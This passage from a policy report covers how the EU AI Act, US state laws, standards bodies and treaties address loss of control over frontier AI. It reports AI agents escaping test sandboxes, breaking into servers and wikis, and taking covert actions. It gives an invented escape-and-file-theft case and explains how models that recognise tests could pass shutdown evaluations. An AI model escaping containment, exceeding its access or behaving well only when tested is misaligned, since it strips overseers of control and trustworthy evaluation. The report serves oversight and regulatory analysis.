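- Evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide its abilities or its aims, with secure access for independent testers.
- Assessments of the abilities and tendencies that undermine control, with clear red lines that somebody can apply in practice.
- Ways to verify that AI systems are trustworthy when developers use them to supervise other AI systems.
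- Methods to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it.
- The use of AI systems that do not act on their own as safer guardrails for those that do.
- Measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and secure means for outside authorities to learn when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold.

The red lines are much the same as the thresholds that ministers in Seoul hoped to propose by February 2025. Seventeen months after that date, scientists still classed them as a research problem.

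The section on assessing the risk adds two dangers that tests on a single model can miss. The first is that people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The contributors report credible fears that such agents could become an "invasive species in cyberspace", and they want guardrails ready beforehand. The second danger is passive loss of control in the economy, culture and government, which they want researched.

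### The comparison with the climate panel

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's member states. Their governments help choose the questions and review the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence.

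| Body | Who writes | What governments do | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts under one chair | Nominate advisers | Yearly, with an update between editions |
| UN Panel | 40 appointed members | Vote on the members and question the co-chairs | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 conference participants | Singapore convenes the meeting; some officials take part as individuals | Two editions in 14 months |
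| IPCC | Scientists | Choose questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Six to seven years |

The UN Panel published its brief about two months after the break-ins it describes. A cycle of six or seven years, by contrast, would outlast several generations of frontier models, so any finding about what they can do would be out of date long before delegates approved it.

Not needing government approval also makes it easier for the Panel to publish findings that some governments would dislike. The brief names an American company in its title, and the United States had voted against creating the Panel. Under a consensus rule, one determined delegation could have delayed the text or removed anything specific from it. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder even at the IPCC as climate change has grown more political.

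The AI reports lack the commitment that comes with government approval. A government whose delegates have accepted a sentence about warming cannot easily dismiss it at the next negotiation. American and Chinese delegates have not approved the Panel's finding that reliable methods of control are lacking, so each government can treat it as the opinion of 40 individuals. If both had approved it, neither could credibly reject a shared threshold by calling the science alarmist.

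The IPCC's slow procedure also catches mistakes, because reviewers have years to go through successive drafts. The Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it issued its September brief as an "advance unedited version". Another round of review might have removed some of the wording that Tucker and colleagues criticise.

When governments negotiated the Panel, developing countries wanted a loose link through which states could give it guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Given the American vote, requiring governments to approve the 2026 report would probably have meant no report at all. Publishing without approval was probably the right choice for a technology that changes this fast, but governments still need another occasion to say which findings they accept.

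### Where the reports have left a trace

The most visible citations are between reports. The UN Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for its judgement that current governance instruments are insufficient, and the Singapore agenda builds partly on the same work. These citations spread a common vocabulary among experts but do not show that any government has acted on the reports.

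The summits that led to the Safety Report have made little use of it. At the Paris summit it ended up in a side event, and the New Delhi Declaration, issued in the same month as the report's second edition, does not cite it.

When California legislators passed a statute on frontier AI in 2025, they cited the principles of a state working group, whose report had drawn on the first edition. This shows how an international assessment can indirectly inform binding law, though the legislators might well have written the same duties without it.

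The UN Panel has a more direct route to governments, because it must present its findings at every Global Dialogue. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must then hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If governments include the Panel's findings on control in those understandings, they will have endorsed the findings without approving the science line by line.

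## Binding law in the EU, and the national laws beside it

Unlike the advice of a scientific panel, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding on developers that sell frontier models in Europe. Together with its code of practice, it is the only body of binding rules covering many countries that names loss of control as a risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those developers and order them to withdraw a model.

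By 6 December it had done neither. Its first cases concern AI agents that got out of test environments, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

### Duties for the most capable models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

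Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training ends, so nobody has to agree first on what the model can do. But danger may not rise with that number, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a finished model can gain abilities when given new tools. The power to designate smaller models fills this gap only if an official notices them.

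Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

The Act covers loss of control in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but creates no duty. Its articles do not use the term. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase also used in the Bletchley Declaration, and adds models that copy themselves or train other models. It attributes the concern to "international approaches", so this is a rare case in which summit language seems to have entered law.

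The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. Before ordering any measures, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

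Unlike the British and American safety institutes, the AI Office can require a developer to give it access to a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights and source code and for all the access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. In urgent cases, the Office can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is already some evidence of a breach.

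Even a recall cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded, and it does not stop a company in California from running the model internally.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act does not specify how to assess a systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is the main way for companies to show that they comply with the Act while European standards bodies are still writing technical standards. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups.

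The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Signatories must complete the whole procedure for loss of control even if they consider it far-fetched.

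The developer first identifies how the harm could come about by considering what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access people will give it. These factors are close to the three conditions for loss of control in the Safety Report. The developer then writes scenarios, which might include a coding agent disabling its own monitoring to finish a task.

Next the developer analyses the risk, using published research, incident databases, expert advice and its own tests. For loss of control, it would probably test whether the model can evade oversight or automate AI research, an ability that the Code lists as a source of systemic risk. Independent testers must also examine the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified testers and found none.

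The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined risk tiers beforehand, based on measurable capabilities, and must leave a safety margin. It may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it, for example by retraining the model, limiting its tools or releasing it to fewer people. The developer's security measures must guard against thieves, disloyal staff and the model copying its own weights to outside systems.

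By the time it releases the model, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with its evidence and its reasons for accepting the risk. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the report also has to cover how the company uses the model to build, oversee or test other models. It must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

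After release, the duty to report serious incidents continues. The deadline for a first report runs from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

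According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules, updates are due every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024. The developer still sets its own risk thresholds under the Code, but it now has to defend them to officials who can ask for the evidence, run their own tests and impose a fine, a role that nobody has under the Seoul text.

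### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, all of which had accepted all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

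A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice is still bound by the Act, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. It is also not bound by the Code's fixed reporting deadlines, because the Act only requires a report "without undue delay".

### An invented case: a model gets out of a test

Suppose a Californian developer has signed the Code, already sells one frontier model in Europe and is testing its successor. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent running on the successor finds a flaw in its sandbox and reaches the internet. It logs in to a software company's server in Lyon with a stolen password and copies some files. The developer's staff notice on Wednesday 3 March and cut the connection. Nobody is harmed, and the French company's services keep running.

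If the Act covers the successor, Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the developer to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The intrusion looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by Monday 8 March. It must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the developer's response. If engineers finish closing the gap on 20 March, the final report is due by 19 May. The developer would also have to reconsider whether the risk from the model is still acceptable. Filing a report is not an admission of breaking the law.

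The company's lawyers might reply that the incident was not serious. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a few copied files may not qualify. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches is broader, but it also uses the word "serious". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies a similar gap for a model that behaves in unintended ways but does no measurable damage, a case to which no deadline obviously applies.

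Article 55 does not mention the French company. If the files contained personal data, EU data protection law requires that company to notify the French authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. It may learn of the breach only if the Californians tell it.

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The harder objection is that the successor was not on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and its definition of such models excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release from the Act. On a plain reading, the developer in the invented case has no duties to the AI Office regarding the successor.

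Pistillo of Apollo Research argues that the exemption is narrower than it looks. A recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Companies normally use their best models in this form, for instance as a coding agent with access to their servers. An exception covers purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

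Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo reads this to mean that a model does not qualify if the legal department also uses it or the company intends to sell it. He thinks testing before internal use still falls outside the Act.

On Pistillo's reading, the Act's application depends on whether the successor was only being tested or was already in use inside the company. It also depends on location, because "putting into service" refers to use in the EU. The case for applying the Act is therefore stronger if staff in Dublin use the agent than if everyone who works with it is in San Francisco. Pistillo calls the question open, and no court has settled it.

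The Commission has two other possible arguments. The first is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and a model that logs in to a company in Lyon has reached the real world. However, this exception seems intended for planned trials, and an accident is hard to fit into that category. The second and better argument is that a developer must assess risks over a model's whole life, which the Code expressly says includes development before release. If the company later sells the successor in Europe, officials could ask why its earlier risk assessment missed the weak sandbox.

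This argument holds only if the company releases the model. A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to sell, but keeps using it in-house to build the next one, could have less to report than a developer that sells a safer model. This is backwards for loss-of-control risk, because a model can escape from a laboratory as easily as from a customer's computer.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

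The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues between the AI Office and companies "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. At the end of August the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. According to Cornelißen, these went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

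The break-ins of 2026 made officials speak more sharply. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that took over a dormant German-language wiki. He would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

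On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had criticised the Paris summit for cutting out discussion of risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the panel that the first requests covered security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other topics as external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

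OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests in October. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

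Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Lawyers doubt that they are, because the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This reasoning is close to the argument about a model's whole life.

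The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time, the exemption for testing is a less convincing defence for it, which may help the Commission in this case.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. They have to supervise dozens of developers, several of which employ more people on a single model. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the AI Office can appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to test models.

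### What the simplification package changed

In summer 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, a package meant to make the rules easier for companies. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that high-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The package also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from 2 December 2026.

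The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. The delay still matters for loss of control, because the postponed rules include the Act's only express requirement for something like a stop button. Makers of high-risk systems will have to let a person interrupt the system and stop it safely. They will also have to guard against people trusting a machine's output too readily, which can lead to passive loss of control. Hospitals and employment agencies will have to wait at least 16 months longer for these protections.

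### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses loss of control more directly than the AI Act does. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

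SB 53 also settles the question the EU left open by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes. Developers must send the state regular summaries of these assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers who report such dangers, which matters because the risk may be visible only to employees.

The Californian law is less helpful once something has gone wrong. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Lyon would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would then have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the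 agent had got in through an unsecured entry point without deceiving anyone, the developer would have nothing to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both state laws are at risk of a federal challenge because Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department, also in December 2025, to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

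China has no general AI law. Its government included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but replaced it in the 2025 plan with a looser promise to work on AI legislation. China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with services offered to the public, many of which must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, a gap similar to the one in EU law.

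Official Chinese guidance is much more explicit about the danger. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warned that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is not binding, though Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards and then rules.

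| | Wording on loss of control | Covers internal use? | First incident report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Humans unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Disputed | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Model evades the control of its developer or user | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
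| New York, RAISE Act | Largely follows California | Largely follows California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, governance framework | Preventing loss of control is a guiding principle | Not binding | None | None |

The American fines are small for a company with billions in revenue. They may still matter, because a finding that a developer broke its own published safety framework would help anyone suing it.

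### Do European rules shape conduct elsewhere?

EU product rules often spread because companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make two versions of a product. AI seems suited to this because a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so a test done for the AI Office is also a test of the model sold in Texas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might indicate the norms that would shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide. Most of the leading American companies signed the Code even though their government was hostile to foreign regulation of AI.

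The evidence that EU rules influence companies is strongest where the rules require documents. American companies now write reports for a European regulator about models they built in California, and OpenAI filed one about the wiki although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The legal duty may not have been decisive in that case, since outside researchers had uncovered the affair and the date of the report is secret. The EU also cannot take credit for the leading companies' safety frameworks, which predate the Code and which California now requires too.

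Cases in which EU law changed how a company trains or contains a model are harder to find. When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training in 2026, neither gave the AI Act as a reason. Companies can also respond to a rule by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta released new Llama models that could process images but withheld them from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Chinese developers that publish their weights have even less to fear from losing European customers.

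The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could have a wider effect than the paperwork has had so far. If either company made binding commitments on how it isolates models during tests, it would have to apply them wherever it tests, mostly in the United States. The Commission would first have to convince the companies, or a court, that the Act covers their internal testing.

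## Technical standards

Developers of frontier models may rely on the EU's Code of Practice until European standards bodies publish a technical standard for the same duties. A technical standard can be much more exact than a law. Under the European standard for bicycle helmets, for example, a laboratory drops each helmet onto an anvil at a set speed and rejects the design if the dummy head inside slows down too quickly.

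No major standards body has published anything comparable for loss of control. The existing documents cover how a company manages its AI work, how testers report scores and, since October 2026, how to prepare for an agent that acts outside its instructions. Nobody knows how to set a pass mark for a model that may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is a harder problem than the slow pace of committees.

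### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A standard has the most force when a law refers to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished European standard accurately reflects the AI Act. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities must then presume that a company following it complies with the Act. A company may still choose another way to comply, as with the Code of Practice.

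California's SB 53 uses standards more loosely. It requires large developers to describe how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks, so a new standard on containing agents would change what they must describe without new legislation.

Customers can also require a standard in their contracts. NIST has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, evaluate AI models for procurement. A company that ignored a voluntary test method could then lose federal sales. Insurers can apply similar pressure by charging more or refusing cover when a client lacks a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has built its business on combining a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

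A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may treat a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio, although radios were not yet common on tugs.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

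The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard for an AI management system, open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Davies explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that a company seeking certification must meet all the main clauses. According to the certification company TÜV NORD, the company must set policies and objectives, put controls in place, monitor their performance, audit itself and keep improving. The compliance firm Speeki notes that the standard does not prescribe technical methods for building AI systems.

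Suppose a certified company plans to train an agent to do long tasks without supervision. It puts an executive in charge, rates it "unlikely" that the agent will break out of its test environment, and assigns a team to watch for this. An auditor checks that the company assessed this risk, that managers reviewed the assessment and that the team exists. The auditor does not have to test the agent, and no clause sets a capability level at which training must stop. If the agent does break out, the company can keep its certificate by investigating and correcting its procedures.

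The certificate has some value for safety, because a company with clear responsibilities and good records will probably notice an escape sooner and have more evidence to give investigators. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate is evidence about how Anthropic is managed, but it does not show whether the company's next model will resist shutdown.

European standards bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026. Even so, a company that follows the standard is not presumed to comply with the AI Act unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

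### The international and European committees

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its most relevant document on loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers what an operator needs to take over a system, such as a view of the system's state and a process for transferring control. This is useful for systems like warehouse robots, but the specification has no test for whether a frontier model is hiding its state from the operator.

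In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on benchmarking (scoring models on a fixed set of tasks) and red-teaming generative AI. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that SC 42 would discuss it that month at a meeting of more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China. The Network of safety institutes has no Chinese testers, so SC 42 is a rare place where experts from the two countries can work on a test method together. This may be difficult, because NIST has instructions to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

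The European committee, JTC 21, is part of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), it is writing standards for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, rather than for frontier models with systemic risk. One subject is human oversight, so its experts have to work out how a person can interrupt a high-risk system. But a hospital that stops a diagnostic product does not stop the general-purpose model behind it, which may be running for thousands of other customers.

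The Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025. The JRC, the Commission's research service, found in 2024 that experts were struggling to agree even on which standards to write. Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, blamed a tight timetable, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. By then, Smith wrote, disputes over working methods and participation rules had divided the experts. The Commission expected the first standards in 2026, with its own review to follow.

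### The American drafts

NIST, the US standards institute, has been quicker, partly because it can publish guidance without the agreement of dozens of countries. Its recent documents refer to "SI" because the federal government has adopted Trump's term "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

Several of the documents concern evaluation. NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, draws on tests of frontier models and acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) introduced a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much a model helps people do dangerous things. A third draft, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026), defines terms for attacks on AI agents, which differ from a loss of control,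 in which the agent itself causes the problem.

The exception is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and published on 16 October 2026. It is the most direct official American guidance on losing control of an agent. Its ten voluntary practices range from preparation to public reporting. They advise developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and expect agents to find and exploit weak points frequently. They also advise developers to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, rehearse incidents, and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.

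The agencies do not specify a time limit for "rapidly", so a developer that needs ten seconds to cut off an agent and one that needs two hours could both say they follow the practice.

| Document | Status | Closest it comes to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | A company must assess and manage its own AI risks |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published in 2024 | How an operator takes over from an automated system |
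| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Proposed in April 2026 | Methods for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI |
| European standards for the AI Act | First ones expected in 2026 | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft | How to run benchmark tests, including on frontier models |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Published in October 2026, voluntary | Containing and terminating agents |

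### Why a pass mark is so hard to write

A standard could require a model to accept shutdown. To check compliance, testers could give the model a task, order it to stop halfway and record whether it obeys. The model might never resist in 1,000 trials.

Even if the model behaves the same way everywhere, after 1,000 runs without a failure testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If users interrupt the agent 100,000 times a day, it could still ignore up to about 300 of those interruptions. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

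More test runs do not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model ignores 5% of shutdown orders in ordinary use, but recognises nine tests in ten and always obeys in those. It will then ignore the order in 5% of the remaining tenth, or 0.5% of all test runs. If the standard allows failures in 1% of runs, the model passes, although its failure rate in ordinary use is five times the limit.

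These figures are invented, but OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that real models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Testers cannot simply correct the score for this, because they would need to know how often the model recognised the test without showing it in its written reasoning.

Testers could make the test more realistic, for example by letting the agent use the open internet. But the more closely a test resembles real use, the more damage a failure can do, as UK AISI learned when its test agents acted against real people and organisations. A standard also normally describes its test in enough detail for any competent laboratory to repeat it, but published tasks can end up in training data. Keeping tasks secret, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions, avoids this but prevents outsiders from checking whether the test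 was fair.

Even when a model is honest, tests can fail to predict its behaviour. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions, and ExecutiveGov reports that the two can differ. This distinction matters for shutdown tests because nobody has a list of all the situations in which someone might want to stop an agent. Japan AISI argues that the real data, tools and other systems an AI system encounters in use also shape its behaviour, so a test before release cannot settle how it will behave.

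In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital can probably learn more about its own system from a tailored assessment, but regulators cannot use it to set one pass mark for every developer.

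A standard can avoid part of this problem by testing the stopping mechanism instead of the model's willingness to stop, because good behaviour during the test would not improve the result. An inspector can measure how many seconds an agent keeps its network connection and computing power after an operator orders it to stop. The agent must not be able to interfere with the mechanism, and inspectors should test it on an agent instructed to resist. Passing this test cannot show that a model is safe, since an agent may do damage before anyone notices.

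### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Agreeing on common definitions of AI incidents requires less scientific knowledge than setting a pass mark, and work on them is further along. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents, so that countries can compare their records.

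NIST, the NSA and CISA instead define an incident by the agent's conduct. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or security measures its operator set, whether or not they cause harm. Something that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident but does not result in one is a near-miss. This category includes many of the blocked attempts that the definition in *The Missing Boundary* leaves out.

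In the invented example, an agent left its sandbox, logged in to a server in Lyon and copied some files. This may be only a hazard under the OECD's definition, unless the copying violated someone's rights or harmed their property. It is clearly a control incident under the American definition. The American definition is better for loss of control because regulators would hear about an escape before anyone got hurt.

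The definition still leaves room for argument because the agencies did not define "significant" and left severity scores to future work. They also excluded cases where an attacker steered the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page. An attack calls for a different remedy, but engineers may need weeks to find out why an agent acted as it did, and a reporting deadline could pass before they know whether an attacker was involved. A country that adopts the definition should therefore require a first report in either case.

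At a NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) gave a more basic reason why incidents are hard to compare, which is that AI failures depend heavily on the setting, the data and the parts of the system involved. NIST's account of the meeting, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists unfinished work, including updating NIST's general guide to computer incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Japan AISI considers that guide inadequate for AI because operators may be unable to see why a system acted as it did, and may then misjudge the extent of the damage and shut down much more than necessary.

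### Whether to wait

The case for waiting is strongest where a standard would certify a model's behaviour. A badly chosen pass mark could be worse than none if developers could show the certificate to regulators, customers and judges as proof of care. Standards are also slow to correct, because the experts who agreed on one have to agree again to change it. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, AI standards often lack clear metrics. The NIST report it describes proposes setting out in advance how a standard is supposed to achieve its goals, so that people can later check whether it did. Nobody can yet explain how a good score on a test of whether a model will accept human control would make the world safer.

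But without standards, developers continue to choose their own tests and thresholds while their models improve. Standards bodies also have ways to publish early. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing and normally reviews them after three years, which is fast for a committee but slow for frontier AI. The American agencies labelled their key practices "Ver 1.0" and expect new technical solutions to change the details.

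Interim standards make sense for things that do not depend on a model's honesty, such as incident forms, protected logs and the time it takes to cut off an agent. If a 60-second limit proves too lenient, a committee can lower it, and every developer will meanwhile have had to build and test a cut-off switch. The experts working on the common standards promised in November 2026 could agree on these interim standards without first settling how likely loss of control is. A pass mark for the model's own behaviour should wait until testers can show that a model that passes also behaves well when it does not know it is being tested.

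## Treaties and the United Nations

No treaty in force deals with loss of control over AI. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and too few parties have ratified it for it to take effect. At the UN, governments have set up a yearly meeting on AI governance, but it has no mandate to negotiate rules. In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, and in early December no such agreement appeared close.

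Older treaties are poorly suited to loss-of-control risk. The main treaty on cybercrime, for example, obliges states to punish people who break into computers intentionally. If an AI agent breaks in on its own, prosecutors may find nobody who intended it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may join its Framework Convention on AI, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States and the UK have signed, but China has not.

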